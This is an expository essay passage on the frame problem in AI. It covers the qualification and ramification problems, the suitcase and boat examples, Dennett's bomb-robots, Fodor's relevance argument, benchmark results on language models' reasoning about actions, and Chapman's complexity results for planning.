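The remaining disagreements are mostly about what counts as solving the frame problem. Thielscher held that successor state axioms leave the inferential frame problem open, and he offered his fluent calculus to solve it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned the assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that a single axiom can describe this effect, so the logic can handle it. But Fodor's example shows that the assumption holds only for a sensible choice of fluents, which the logic doesn't determine.

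Vo and Foo object that many of the solutions assume a fluent changes only through an action that the reasoner knows can change it. This assumption fails in Kautz's car example. If the axioms allow a car to leave only when its owner drives it away, and the owner has only waited, then learning that the car has gone produces a contradiction, and a program using monotonic logic can't withdraw its earlier conclusion. The monotonic solutions, including Reiter's, also assume that actions always succeed. Vo and Foo doubt that researchers can solve the frame problem first and add failed actions later, because a program that allows for unexpected failure needs nonmonotonic reasoning from the start.

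## Missing oars and a suitcase with two latches: preconditions and indirect effects

Reiter's solution leaves two problems unsolved. The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list everything that might stop an action from working. The *ramification problem* is that an action can have too many indirect effects, in too many combinations, for anyone to list them for each action.

*On Action Theory Change* (Varzinczak, 2014) illustrates the qualification and ramification problems with an agent that buys coffee from a machine. The designer states that a token is enough to buy a coffee, but this misses a qualification, because the agent's arm may rust and stick. A ramification of buying the coffee is that the agent holds a hot drink. The program should infer this from the general fact that coffee is hot, without the designer having to list it as an effect of buying.

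### A boat with no oars

McCarthy used an old puzzle to discuss qualifications in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Solvers assume that the boat works, although the puzzle doesn't mention oars or rule out a leak. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy imagined an annoying solver who raises both objections and, once the puzzle-setter has dealt with them, suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

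Suppose a designer tries to put the conditions into the rule for crossing:

boat-here(s) ∧ has-oars(s) ∧ ¬leaking(s) → across(result(cross, s))

This is false as a general law, because the oars may not fit the rowlocks. The designer can add a condition about rowlocks and another about ice, but for any such list it is easy to describe a case where every condition holds and the boat still doesn't get across. In such a case, a program using classical logic ends up with contradictory beliefs.

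A longer list is also harder to use, because the program has to prove every condition before it can apply the rule, including that there is no leak, no ice and no monster. The puzzle supplies none of these facts, so a program whose rule listed them all could never prove that anyone can cross.

A default avoids both difficulties:

boat-here(s) ∧ ¬ab(boat, s) → across(result(cross, s))

The crossing rule is that the boat gets across unless something is abnormal about it. Separate axioms describe the abnormalities, such as missing oars. Under circumscription, a program with no information about the oars infers that the crossing will work, and withdraws that conclusion if it is told they are missing. The designer can later add an axiom about ice without changing the crossing rule.

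However, somebody still has to think of the exceptions. If no axiom connects ice with abnormality, a program will predict a successful crossing even when its input includes the fact that the river is frozen. The default is also the same whatever the stakes, so it applies equally to a pleasure boat and a ship's lifeboat, though it would be foolish not to check the lifeboat for oars.

Defaults about success can also conflict. In the usual example, somebody pushes a potato into a car's tailpipe and then turns the key. Normally both actions work. In the intended model, the potato goes in and the car fails to start. In another model, the push fails for no known reason, the tailpipe stays clear and the car starts. Each model has one abnormality, so circumscription does not rule out either. Thielscher, who gave this counterexample in 1996, noted its resemblance to the Yale shooting problem. His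 remedy was to assume that nothing is abnormal at the start and that later abnormalities arise only as effects of what happens. This keeps the intended model, in which the potato causes the car's failure, and rules out the other, in which nothing causes the push to fail.

Another option is to assign a probability to failure. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues give the example of shutting down a computer, which works with probability 0.9 and leaves the computer on with probability 0.1. They point out that an expert might replace the probabilities with the conditions under which the computer stays on. The probability of failure covers obstacles that nobody has listed, but it doesn't show which one to remove. Varzinczak works out how to revise the laws with as little change as possible after an action surprises the agent. His approach doesn't assume any solution to the qualification problem.

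### The suitcase

The standard example of a ramification comes from Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*. A suitcase has two latches, *L₁* and *L₂*, and springs open when both are up. As a constraint on every situation:

up(L₁, s) ∧ up(L₂, s) → open(s)

A designer could do without the constraint by adding "the suitcase opens if the other latch is up" to the entry for each latch, which is manageable for one suitcase. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) describes a switch that belongs to *n* circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. If every action law must specify one complete combination of switch positions, the shared switch needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, or 2,048 for ten circuits. A format with a separate conditional effect for each bulb would need far fewer, but a new constraint could still force the designer to revise the entries for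 many existing actions.

Indirect effects can also form long chains. In another of Thielscher's examples, a switch turns off a light, somebody runs into a chair in the dark, the chair falls into a television, and the imploding television sets off the fire alarm. He suggests that a single step should cover everything that happens before anyone can intervene.

It therefore seems better to state the constraint once and let the program work out the consequences. Suppose the first latch is down, the second is up and the suitcase is closed. Somebody flips the first latch up. If everything else stayed the same, both latches would be up and the suitcase would be closed, which is the one combination that the constraint forbids. Something else must change, and the constraint leaves three possibilities:

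| First latch | Second latch | Suitcase | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | open | first latch, suitcase |
| up | down | closed | first latch, second latch |
| up | down | open | all three |

A rule of minimal change rejects the last row, because it includes all the changes in each of the other rows plus one more. The rule cannot decide between the first two rows, because each has two changes and neither set contains the other. The program therefore cannot rule out that flipping one latch up makes the other drop.

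The trouble is that the constraint has no direction. It is logically equivalent to this:

up(L₁, s) ∧ ¬open(s) → ¬up(L₂, s)

This version is just as true of the suitcase, and it lets anyone who sees a closed suitcase with its first latch up infer that the second is down. But it is unreliable for predicting what flipping a latch will do. Thielscher makes the same point with a bulb that is on exactly when two switches are both closed. If the second switch is already closed, closing the first should turn on the bulb, but the constraint equally allows the second switch to open instead.

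### Giving the rule a direction

Lin's answer was to add a predicate to the situation calculus. *Caused(p, v, s)* means that something causes fluent *p* to have the value *v* in situation *s*. The rule for the suitcase becomes:

up(L₁, s) ∧ up(L₂, s) → Caused(open, true, s)

Under another axiom, a fluent is true if something causes it to be true. *Embracing Occlusion in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (Gustafsson and Doherty, 1996) describes the next steps in Lin's method. The method first minimises *Caused*, so that only the effect axioms and causal rules can supply causes. It then adds the frame axiom, by which a fluent keeps its value unless something causes it to have a particular value.

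In the suitcase example, flipping the first latch causes it to be up. No rule causes the second latch to move, so the frame axiom keeps it up. This rules out the model in which the second latch drops. With both latches up, the causal rule opens the suitcase.

In a 1998 debate, Peter Grünwald objected that it wasn't clear what has to happen in the real world for something to cause a fluent to have a value, in Lin's sense. McCain (1997), in *Causality in Commonsense Reasoning about Actions*, had argued that prediction and planning don't need a full account of cause and effect. In his example, a switch controls two lights, A and B. Whenever A is on, the switch causes B to be on, so the rule "if A is on, then something causes B to be on" is true even though A has no influence on B. A program can use such rules to work out which histories are possible, which is all that prediction and planning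 require. The rules are not enough for explanation, since the program might report that B is on because A is.

Cycles are a harder problem for causal rules. Gustafsson and Doherty show that a rule by which a fluent causes itself lets the fluent become true with no outside cause. Lin therefore allowed no cycles, but some devices seem to need them. Thielscher describes two switches joined by a spring so that they cannot both be closed. Closing either one opens the other. His method first computes the direct effect, which briefly leaves both switches closed, and then applies causal rules one at a time. That intermediate state is the same whichever switch was just closed, so the method also records what has changed so far. Lin and Soutchanski (2011) say in *Causal Theories of Actions Revisited* that causal approaches generally agree about rules without cycles but differ about mutual dependence.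 They extended Lin's theory to cyclic rules by adding one more minimisation.

### McIlraith's solution, and when it works

McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, gives a procedure for compiling constraints and effect axioms into successor state axioms. The program that uses them then has nothing left to minimise. For the suitcase, the procedure starts with the latches, which somebody can lift or lower (the condition that the action must be possible is left out here):

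Up(x, do(a, s)) ↔ a = lift(x) ∨ (Up(x, s) ∧ a ≠ lower(x))

It then reads the constraint in one direction only, as a statement of what opens the suitcase, and assumes that nothing else does:

Open(do(a, s)) ↔ Open(s) ∨ (Up(L₁, do(a, s)) ∧ Up(L₂, do(a, s)))

The right-hand side still mentions the situation after the action. The last step removes this by substituting the axiom for the latches:

Open(do(a, s)) ↔ Open(s) ∨ ([a = lift(L₁) ∨ (Up(L₁, s) ∧ a ≠ lower(L₁))] ∧ [a = lift(L₂) ∨ (Up(L₂, s) ∧ a ≠ lower(L₂))])

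A program can now predict whether the suitcase will be open from the action and the current situation alone. If the second latch is up and somebody lifts the first, both square brackets are true, so the suitcase opens. The second latch stays up by its own axiom. (No action in this small theory shuts the suitcase again.)

McIlraith's main example is the water supply of a power plant. If the power supply and the pump are working and the pump is on, water enters a pipe. When somebody turns on the pump, minimal change permits three outcomes: water enters the pipe, the power supply fails, or the pump fails. The compiled axioms permit only the first.

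The "sometimes" in the title refers to several conditions. The designer must be able to arrange the fluents in layers, so that the rules for each fluent depend only on fluents in lower layers. In the suitcase, the latches form the lower layer and "open" the upper one. The layering requirement rules out cycles such as Thielscher's spring. As in Reiter's solution, the axioms must be complete and must never make a fluent both true and false, but here these requirements also apply to the constraints. McIlraith considers these assumptions reasonable for industrial equipment that has a fixed set of parts, a controlled environment and no feedback loops, but makes no firm claim about how common such cases are.

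The compiled axioms can also become very long. Even in the simplified power plant, the axiom for water entering the pipe includes ten actions. In such cases, McIlraith recommends stopping before the final substitution.

The designer also has to decide whether each constraint is a qualification, which rules out some actions, or a ramification, which gives actions indirect effects. In the power plant, the pump and the manual filling system must not both be on. McIlraith treats this as a qualification, so nobody can turn on manual filling while the pump is running. Thielscher's spring also keeps two things from both being on, but there the constraint is a ramification, so switching one on turns the other off. The two constraints have the same logical form, so the form alone doesn't determine which reading is right. McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*,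 express both kinds as causal laws and require every change to have a cause. Roughly, if an action would force a change that nothing causes, the action is impossible.

Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, turned the causal approach into a working tool for writing planning domains. He compares the task to working out what happens in a large C program when one pointer's value changes. Listing the effects on all the other pointers is very hard, but the principle behind them is simply that pointers to the same memory location have the same value. In a world of blocks, the designer states only that stacking puts one block on another, plus general rules, such as that a block on another block is not on the table. The system works out the remaining effects and produces both successor state axioms and STRIPS-style lists. Its main limitation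 is that the designer must specify a finite set of objects, because the system has to work through each named object in turn.

### Tests of language models

A large language model can take a description of a domain in ordinary English, without axioms. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such models reason about actions in eight domains from planning competitions, including stacking blocks and operating satellites. Each question describes an initial state and a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions. An answer set solver worked out the consequences of the actions to provide the correct answers. Of the 3,498 questions in the test set, 2,195 are true-or-false and the rest need a free answer, often a complete list.

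The models date from 2024, so their scores are a historical baseline and don't show how well current systems perform. These are the percentages of correct free answers, before the researchers added any indirect effects:

| Question | GPT-4o, after 1 / 10 / 19 actions | Llama 3.1 70B, after 1 / 10 / 19 actions |
|---|---|---|
| What is true of one object? | 88.5 / 82.0 / 67.4 | 71.2 / 62.0 / 67.4 |
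| What is true of the whole state? | 73.3 / 74.4 / 75.5 | 64.4 / 60.5 / 51.0 |
| What does a further action change? | 82.5 / 76.1 / 76.6 | 67.5 / 65.2 / 46.8 |
| Which actions are possible? | 27.1 / 34.1 / 41.7 | 33.3 / 40.9 / 29.8 |

The models had some trouble with persistence. As the sequences grew longer, the models became less accurate on facts that no action ever changes, such as which locations connect, but stayed about as accurate on facts that actions change directly. Handa and colleagues suggest that the models overlooked the permanent facts because they don't appear in any action's effects.

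Questions about preconditions were much harder than questions about effects. The precondition questions required identifying either the first impossible action in a sequence or every action possible at the end. The descriptions stated all the preconditions, so the low scores reflect difficulty in applying a known list. The qualification problem, in which the list itself is incomplete, did not arise.

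The small Llama 3.1 8B averaged 17.0% on free-answer questions about ten-action sequences. After further training on questions from the benchmark, it averaged 55.7%, close to GPT-4o's 57.0%.

To test indirect effects, the researchers added fluents that depend on other fluents. For example, a block is "stable" if it is clear and on the table, and it is clear if no other block is on it. GPT-4o got none of the free-answer questions right, while OpenAI's o1-preview, a model built for longer reasoning, got 7 of 38 (18.4%). The gap was smaller on true-or-false questions, where GPT-4o averaged between 57% and 81%, depending on the length of the sequence, and o1-preview between 71% and 86%. These percentages are rough because there were so few questions.

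GPT-4o often left out the new fluents altogether, even though the description explained them. Handa and colleagues suspect that its training data included the original competition domains and that it was reproducing their usual effects. The model o1-preview identified most of the new fluents, but it had difficulty with those that involved negation and sometimes omitted fluents from its final list.

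## Dennett's robot and the bomb: from persistence to relevance

Causal rules like Lin's let a program infer that anything on a wagon moves when the wagon does. A robot with thousands of such rules still has to decide which inferences to make before it acts, and when to stop inferring. Dennett illustrated this difficulty in 1984 with a story about three robots and a bomb.

### Three robots

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb that will soon go off. It finds the room and the key. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 chooses an action called PULLOUT (Wagon, Room, t) and gets the wagon out in time. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but hadn't realised that pulling out the wagon would bring the bomb along with the battery.

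The designers conclude that their next robot must deduce the side effects of its actions as well as the intended effects. They build R1D1, the "robot-deducer", and put it in much the same situation. It also thinks of PULLOUT and starts working through the consequences. It proves that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as R1D1 begins to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

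The designers then build R2D1, the "robot-relevant-deducer", which labels implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications, each of which it has to put on a list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again.

R1 fails because it doesn't infer an effect of its action, though it has all the facts it needs. Dennett connects this failure with the STRIPS rule, under which a turkey sandwich stays in the kitchen when somebody carries the plate it is on to the table. A designer can patch the definition of "carry", but Dennett expects each patch to cause new trouble. Later work on ramifications gives a better repair, since one general rule about objects resting on other objects covers the turkey, the battery and the bomb.

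R1D1 could use such a rule, but the robot makes too many inferences. The bomb's new location is one of an unlimited number of true conclusions, and nothing in the logic makes R1D1 derive it early.

R2D1 has to derive each implication before it can label it, so labeling adds to the work it was meant to reduce. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who argued that adding axioms about relevance wouldn't help, because in classical logic they would leave all the unwanted theorems in place and add new ones about how irrelevant those theorems are. Dennett wanted a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", without first examining what it ignores.

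### How much of this is the 1969 problem

The proof about the walls is an example of the 1969 frame problem. R1D1 spends time proving that something stays the same, which a persistence default would let it assume. The proof about the wheels is different, because pulling the wagon really does turn them. A robot that handled unchanged facts perfectly could still waste its last seconds on that proof.

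Suppose the designers gave R1D1 a full set of Reiter's successor state axioms, extended to cover things on wagons. If asked where the bomb would be after PULLOUT, the robot could answer correctly with little work. But nobody asks, and the axioms don't make the robot check. McCarthy and Hayes had set aside the problem of choosing what to check, since their Missouri program only checked proofs.

Dennett argues that better knowledge doesn't help either. He imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect. It believes with probability 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, with probability 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and with probability 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It still has to pick out the belief about the bomb from all the others. An agent could therefore have all the right expectations and fail to use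 the one that matters. For this reason, Dennett rejects the view that the frame problem is just the old philosophical problem of induction, which is how experience can justify beliefs about the future.

People seem to manage this constantly. Dennett's example is making a midnight snack, which involves knowing that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle and that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. Nobody thinks about these things while making a sandwich, but somebody who found the beer glass glued to the shelf would be surprised, and surprise requires an expectation. Dennett inferred that people must quickly use a great deal of such information without being aware of it. He had no solution, and considered the puzzle "everyone's problem" rather than a special embarrassment for AI.

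### Fodor's case against computation

Fodor drew a much gloomier conclusion. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) he divided the mind into two kinds of process. Modules, such as those for early vision and for parsing sentences, use a restricted store of information. Central processes, which settle what a person believes, are "informationally unencapsulated", meaning that nothing fixed in advance limits what might be relevant to them. When someone decides whether to carry an umbrella, clouds are relevant, but so are the facts that the cloud is factory smoke, that the route runs through a covered arcade, or that a colleague keeps a spare at the office, and no one could list all such facts beforehand.

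Fodor's argument has two parts that are easy to confuse. The first is about how many beliefs a person has. If any of them could be relevant, a process that has to search them all will take far too long. Fodor thought a person has far too many beliefs to search just to decide about an umbrella. He called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

The other part concerns the kind of property that good reasoning depends on. How much a new belief complicates a person's view of the world depends on what else the person believes. The same sentence, "The bridge is closed," barely affects the plans of somebody who intends to take the train and upsets those of somebody who intends to drive. But on the classical computational theory of mind, a mental process responds only to the form of the representations it works on. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), replying to Fodor, define the relevant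 features as intrinsic ones, which a representation has regardless of its relations to others. A process confined to those features of one sentence can't detect how well the sentence fits with everything else the person believes. Fodor concluded that cognitive processes in general probably aren't computations of this sort, and that cognitive scientists had no idea what to try next.

The second part is weaker than it looks, because local steps can compute a property of a whole if they cover all of it. An adding machine, for example, handles one digit at a time but finds a total that depends on every figure in the column. Covering all of a person's beliefs this way would take too long, so the argument about form relies on the argument about size.

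### Which changes count

Defining what is relevant to an action as whatever the action changes raises another difficulty, because how many things an action changes depends on which predicates the designer has allowed. Fodor's example is the fridgeon, which is any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. A similar predicate causes trouble for the robot. With ordinary predicates, pulling out the wagon changes the locations of the wagon, the battery and the bomb, and the walls stay as they were. But if the robot's vocabulary includes "wagoneer", true of any object in the universe while the wagon is in that room, the same action changes a fact about every object.

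The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which also depends on the choice of predicates. Goodman calls something "grue" if it is green before a certain date and blue from then on. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green".

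In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, Sperber and Wilson (1996) argue that nobody thinks in fridgeons because nothing further follows from inferring that a particle is one. If someone infers that food is refrigerated, it follows that the food will keep longer and taste different, and those facts have consequences in turn. Useful concepts usually belong to some theory of causes. Sperber and Wilson admit that astrology is also rich in inferences, and they rely on evolution having favoured theories that are roughly true. This plausibly explains how people came to have their concepts, but it helps the designer of R1D1 less, because the designer has to choose the predicates before the robot has learned anything.

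### "A bunch of bananas"

Some AI researchers protested bluntly that philosophers had changed the subject. Hayes wrote in 1987 that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". McDermott subtitled his contribution to the same volume "Why AI Is Innocent of the Frame Problem". He pointed out that most programs use a "sleeping dog" strategy to update their model of the world. They alter the entries for what an action changes and leave the rest alone, without proving, for example, that the walls are still the same colour.

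McCarthy's *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985) was friendlier. He proposed keeping "frame problem" for the narrow problem and renaming the general one, and he liked McDermott's suggestion, the "prediction problem". He also agreed with McDermott that nonmonotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem. The following year, McDermott and Hanks published the Yale shooting problem, which challenged that view. By the time of *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy thought that "persistence problem" might have been a better name.

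The AI researchers were right about the names, but renaming the larger problem doesn't solve it for Dennett's robot. *The frame problem blues. Once more, with feeling* (1994) remarks that people trying to clarify the problem sometimes declare that its hard parts are not the real problem.

Like STRIPS, the sleeping-dog strategy saves work on everything that stays the same, but somebody or something must first determine what has changed.

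Dennett remarked that a "walking encyclopedia" would walk over a cliff unless it could find the right knowledge in time. McCarthy replied that an encyclopedia containing only knowledge wouldn't even walk. It would also need a mechanism that reasons from the facts to what it should do. He had proposed such a mechanism in 1958, and acknowledged that nobody had yet built it.

### Are quick, fallible methods enough?

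McDermott also observed that people often fail to foresee the consequences of what they do. Nobody finds everything that is relevant, so a theory of thinking doesn't have to explain how anyone could.

Sperber and Wilson built this into a theory. Suppose you are choosing a main course for your grandmother. You remember that she likes Italian food and raves about a restaurant known for its osso buco, so you decide on osso buco. You don't recall that she once complained that good veal is hard to find. By Fodor's standard you were irrational, since you ignored relevant evidence that you had. Sperber and Wilson think the standard is wrong because it counts the benefit of finding more evidence but not the effort.

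They define information as more relevant the more it affects a person's beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. The mind can't calculate this for every fact in memory, so it starts with whatever is easiest to notice and recall. That works better than chance because attention and memory aren't random. People notice sudden noises more than constant ones, and seeing a snake brings to mind what they know about snakes. Several lines of thought compete for resources, which determines when each one stops. Those that keep affecting beliefs get more effort, and the others fade.

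This account deals well with Dennett's room. A ticking bomb attracts attention and prompts thoughts about explosions and distance, whereas thinking about wall colour produces no effects and stops. R1D1 had no such bias and worked through its theorems in whatever order they came.

Fodor objected to such proposals that a heuristic must still draw a boundary around what it considers, and that somebody has to explain how it draws the boundary in the right place. Chow (2013), who distinguishes six guises of the frame problem, likewise argues that heuristic solutions miss an important part of it, and that people avoid the problem more than they solve it. Sperber and Wilson would reply that the boundary is often in the wrong place. They only sketch how evolution and learning produce it. Their account also predicts that the method will go wrong when the decisive fact is dull and an unimportant one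 is striking.

### The global workspace

Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, attacked Fodor's premise that an unencapsulated process must be too slow. A large number of beliefs is not an obstacle in itself, because a well-organised store doesn't require an exhaustive search. A program can find an item in a balanced, ordered tree in about log₂ *n* steps, or about 30 for a billion items. They also called the design of Dennett's robot "absurd" because it considers every alternative in turn before acting.

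Fast lookup doesn't solve the problem, because the robot must still know what to look up. Shanahan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a search engine, which can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. The puzzle is how a thinker could work out that it needed to look up bananas and mandolins.

The 2005 paper proposes dividing this job among many specialist processes, as in global workspace theory, which Baars had developed as a theory of consciousness. The specialists run at once and compete for access to a shared workspace. The winner's information goes out to all of them, and they respond to it and compete again. When somebody sees an elephant in an inkblot, a process that constantly checks for elephant shapes responds without a central process having to test for a face, then a butterfly, then an elephant.

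In Dennett's story, the plan to pull out the wagon would be broadcast to every specialist. The one that tracks which objects rest on others would respond that the bomb is on the wagon, and the one that deals with danger would respond to that information. Specialists for colour would not respond, and the system would not have to list them as irrelevant.

Shanahan and Baars tested the idea against computer models of analogy, which Fodor considered the purest example of a process that can draw on anything. In one early model, ARCS, the work of retrieving a memory can grow with the square of the number of memories, which they admitted gave them little support. Another model, MAC/FAC ("many are called, few are chosen"), first applies a quick, crude filter and then compares the survivors carefully. If parallel hardware gives each memory its own matcher, the matching time hardly depends on the number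 of memories.

This is a good reply to the claim that no computation could be fast enough, but it is less complete as an account of relevance. In a footnote, Shanahan and Baars suggest that each specialist could rate its own relevance, and the highest rating would win. An elephant detector can do this by measuring how much the blot resembles an elephant. It is harder to see how the specialist for things on wagons would calculate that its contribution matters more in this situation than the squeak of the wheels. In *On Fodor's Problem*, Carruthers proposed a related division of labour, in which sentences of natural language combine the outputs of separate modules.

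### What language models do

What a language model learned in training is spread over billions of numerical weights rather than stored as a list of beliefs to go through. The model computes each next word by passing the text so far through these weights. The work needed for one word depends on the size of the network and the length of the text, not on how many implications the text has, so the model can't get stuck on the walls and wheels as R1D1 did. Models often bring up the right consideration, from a huge range of subjects, without anything that looks like an explicit search.

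They may also have inherited a solution to the problem of fridgeons. People who write about kitchens mention cold food but hardly ever fridgeons, so a model trained on their writing picks up a vocabulary that already divides the world in useful ways.

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, gave 13 model set-ups a task meant to capture the philosophers' version of the problem. The model acts as a city guide and receives ten facts, including mimosa in bloom, a building that could collapse, ice cream at a shopping mall and delays at the station. It must say which facts affect the route to the library. Then the path near the café closes and the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum, which makes the station delays relevant. Each model answered five times, and each answer was scored out of 60. Several commercial models, including Claude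 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT o3, scored consistently high, while the scores of the open models, all with fewer than four billion parameters, varied.

The result shows that models could revise what they treated as relevant when the task changed. But the prompt had already reduced the world to ten facts, and the model was told to sort them by relevance. R2D1 had the same task, but with far more items to sort.

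In early 2026, a question circulated about someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. This is a harder test of relevance than the reasoning tests with blocks and satellites, because the question doesn't mention that precondition. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) presents it as a clean modern example of the frame problem and reports that most leading models failed it at the first attempt.

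In this report's terms, the car wash example is a case of the relevance problem. The persistence part is trivial because the car stays at home if the owner walks. A STRIPS planner would solve the problem at once, given an entry for washing with the precondition that the car is at the car wash, but whoever wrote that entry would have done the part that was difficult for the models.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" when they had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing first. Across three scenarios of this type, six of the models together got only 9 of 108 prompts right, while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18. The experimenters also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. A model that applied the constraint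 would choose driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, mentioning the car wash shifted the models towards driving by a roughly constant amount, and distance still influenced the answer.

Removing the distance from the question moved every model towards driving. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) found the same mistake in Gemini and DeepSeek with a distance of 50 metres, and calls it "salience bias". Sperber and Wilson's theory suggests that a quick method would make this mistake, because the number is striking and the need to bring the car is too obvious to mention.

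The models had the knowledge they needed. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, instructions to reason in a fixed structure raised one model's score from 0% to 85%. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 100 of 100 trials with such instructions alone. When the experimenters placed the same instructions inside two longer prompts like those used in commercial products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. Like R1 with the bomb, the model had the fact but did not always use it. All these scores are for particular models and a few trick questions from the first half of 2026, so they don't establish a limit on later systems.

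### Does this answer Fodor?

Fodor's pessimism about what machines can do has proved wrong. Language models run on ordinary computers, answer within seconds, and can draw on anything they have learned, including to make analogies between distant subjects. They miss relevant things, as people do, but Fodor's puzzle was how anyone ever finds them.

Fodor's narrower claim was about processes that work step by step on sentence-like representations and respond only to their form. Language models don't refute it, because their internal processing doesn't clearly fit that description. A follower of Fodor could even take their success as a sign that the classical theory was wrong. However, Shanahan and Baars, citing earlier work by Haselager and van Rappard, noted that the frame problem is just as much an issue for theories of mind based on neural networks, if those theories have to explain the systematic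 structure of thought. On that view, changing the architecture isn't enough to avoid the problem.

*Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that language models have only exchanged the old difficulty for a "prediction frame problem". It claims that models are confined to static, well-defined settings and their original training data, and can't learn incrementally as language changes. The first part is out of date, because models now read new documents, use search tools and act on the results while they work. A typical model's weights still stay fixed during use, so whatever it learns from a conversation is lost unless something stores it. But a system with this limit on learning could still be good at picking out what matters from the information it already has.

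Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" are sensitive to relevance that depends on context. By that definition, someone who builds such a system must still explain how it works to solve the problem. Dennett had compared philosophers who describe thinking without its mechanism to people who explain a conjuring trick by saying that the magician only seems to saw the lady in half. Engineers can build language models that show much of the sensitivity to context-dependent relevance that Wheeler describes, and can inspect every number inside them, but they can't yet explain in general how those numbers lead a model to treat the bomb as relevant and the walls as irrelevant.

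## Pengi and Brooks's robots: the frame problem as an argument against planning

In the mid-1980s several AI researchers concluded that an agent could act sensibly without making plans or keeping a detailed model of the world. Chapman, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, dates the change to 1985, when he and others independently came to this view. The frame problem gave the critics of planning one of their main arguments. Pieced together from several of them, it runs roughly as follows:

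1. A planning agent chooses its actions by consulting a stored model of the world.
2. The world keeps changing, so the agent must update the model after every action.
3. No general method of deciding what to update is cheap enough for an agent to use.
4. People and animals nevertheless act capably in a changing world.
5. They must therefore work in some other way, and so must any capable robot.

The critics have different problems in mind when they assert the third premise. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, means the computation needed to work out which facts will hold after a series of actions, which is close to Thielscher's inferential frame problem. The roboticist Rodney Brooks means that a stored description goes out of date whenever something moves, whether or not the robot moved it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, means the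 relevance problem, and so does Wheeler. Evidence for the premise in one of these senses may not support it in another.

### Chapman's results on planning

Chapman's thesis work, which became a journal article in 1987, is the most mathematical part of the case against planning. He wanted a planner as a component for another project and tried to copy the best one available. After three failed attempts he had a program that worked, "but no idea why". He then built a simpler planner, TWEAK, and proved that any plan it returns is correct and that it will find a plan if one exists.

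TWEAK leaves the order of steps open until there is a reason to settle it. Someone who has to buy milk and post a letter, for example, needn't decide at once which to do first. But such a planner needs a test, which Chapman calls a truth criterion, for whether a fact will hold at a given point in the plan, whatever order the steps end up in. Roughly, his criterion is that the fact holds if the starting situation or an earlier step makes it true, and no step that might come in between makes it false. (A further clause covers steps that make the fact true again.) For a plan with *n* steps, a program has to check about *n*³ combinations, which is manageable.

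Chapman proposed viewing the frame problem as the search for an efficient truth criterion. TWEAK has one because its actions, like those of STRIPS, have fixed lists of effects. He thought this restriction made the program "almost useless as a real-world planner".

He explained the trouble with richer effects using an example from a colleague, David McAllester. Block D has room for two blocks on top, and a plan contains three steps, in no fixed order, that put blocks A, B and C on D. Each step requires at least one free space on D and uses one up. The criterion tests whether any single step could take away the last space. Putting either B or C on D only reduces the free spaces from two to one, so both steps pass. According to the criterion, there will therefore be room for A, but if B and C both go first, there is none.

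A planner could avoid the mistake by checking every possible order, but ten unordered steps have 3,628,800 orders. Checking every group of steps also becomes impractical as plans grow. Chapman proved that the problem is NP-hard once an action's effects can depend on the situation or be indirect, as when a block moves because the block underneath it moves. The suitcase and the wagon require these kinds of effects. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, which here is the size of the plan.

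He also proved that planning is undecidable, meaning no program can determine for every planning problem whether a plan exists. The proof encodes an arbitrary computer program as a planning problem and requires a starting situation with infinitely many facts. If an action's effects can depend on the situation, planning is undecidable even with a finite starting situation. Neither result applies to a domain with a fixed, finite set of true-or-false fluents. The robot's room with the vase, for example, has 128 states, so a program can search them all.

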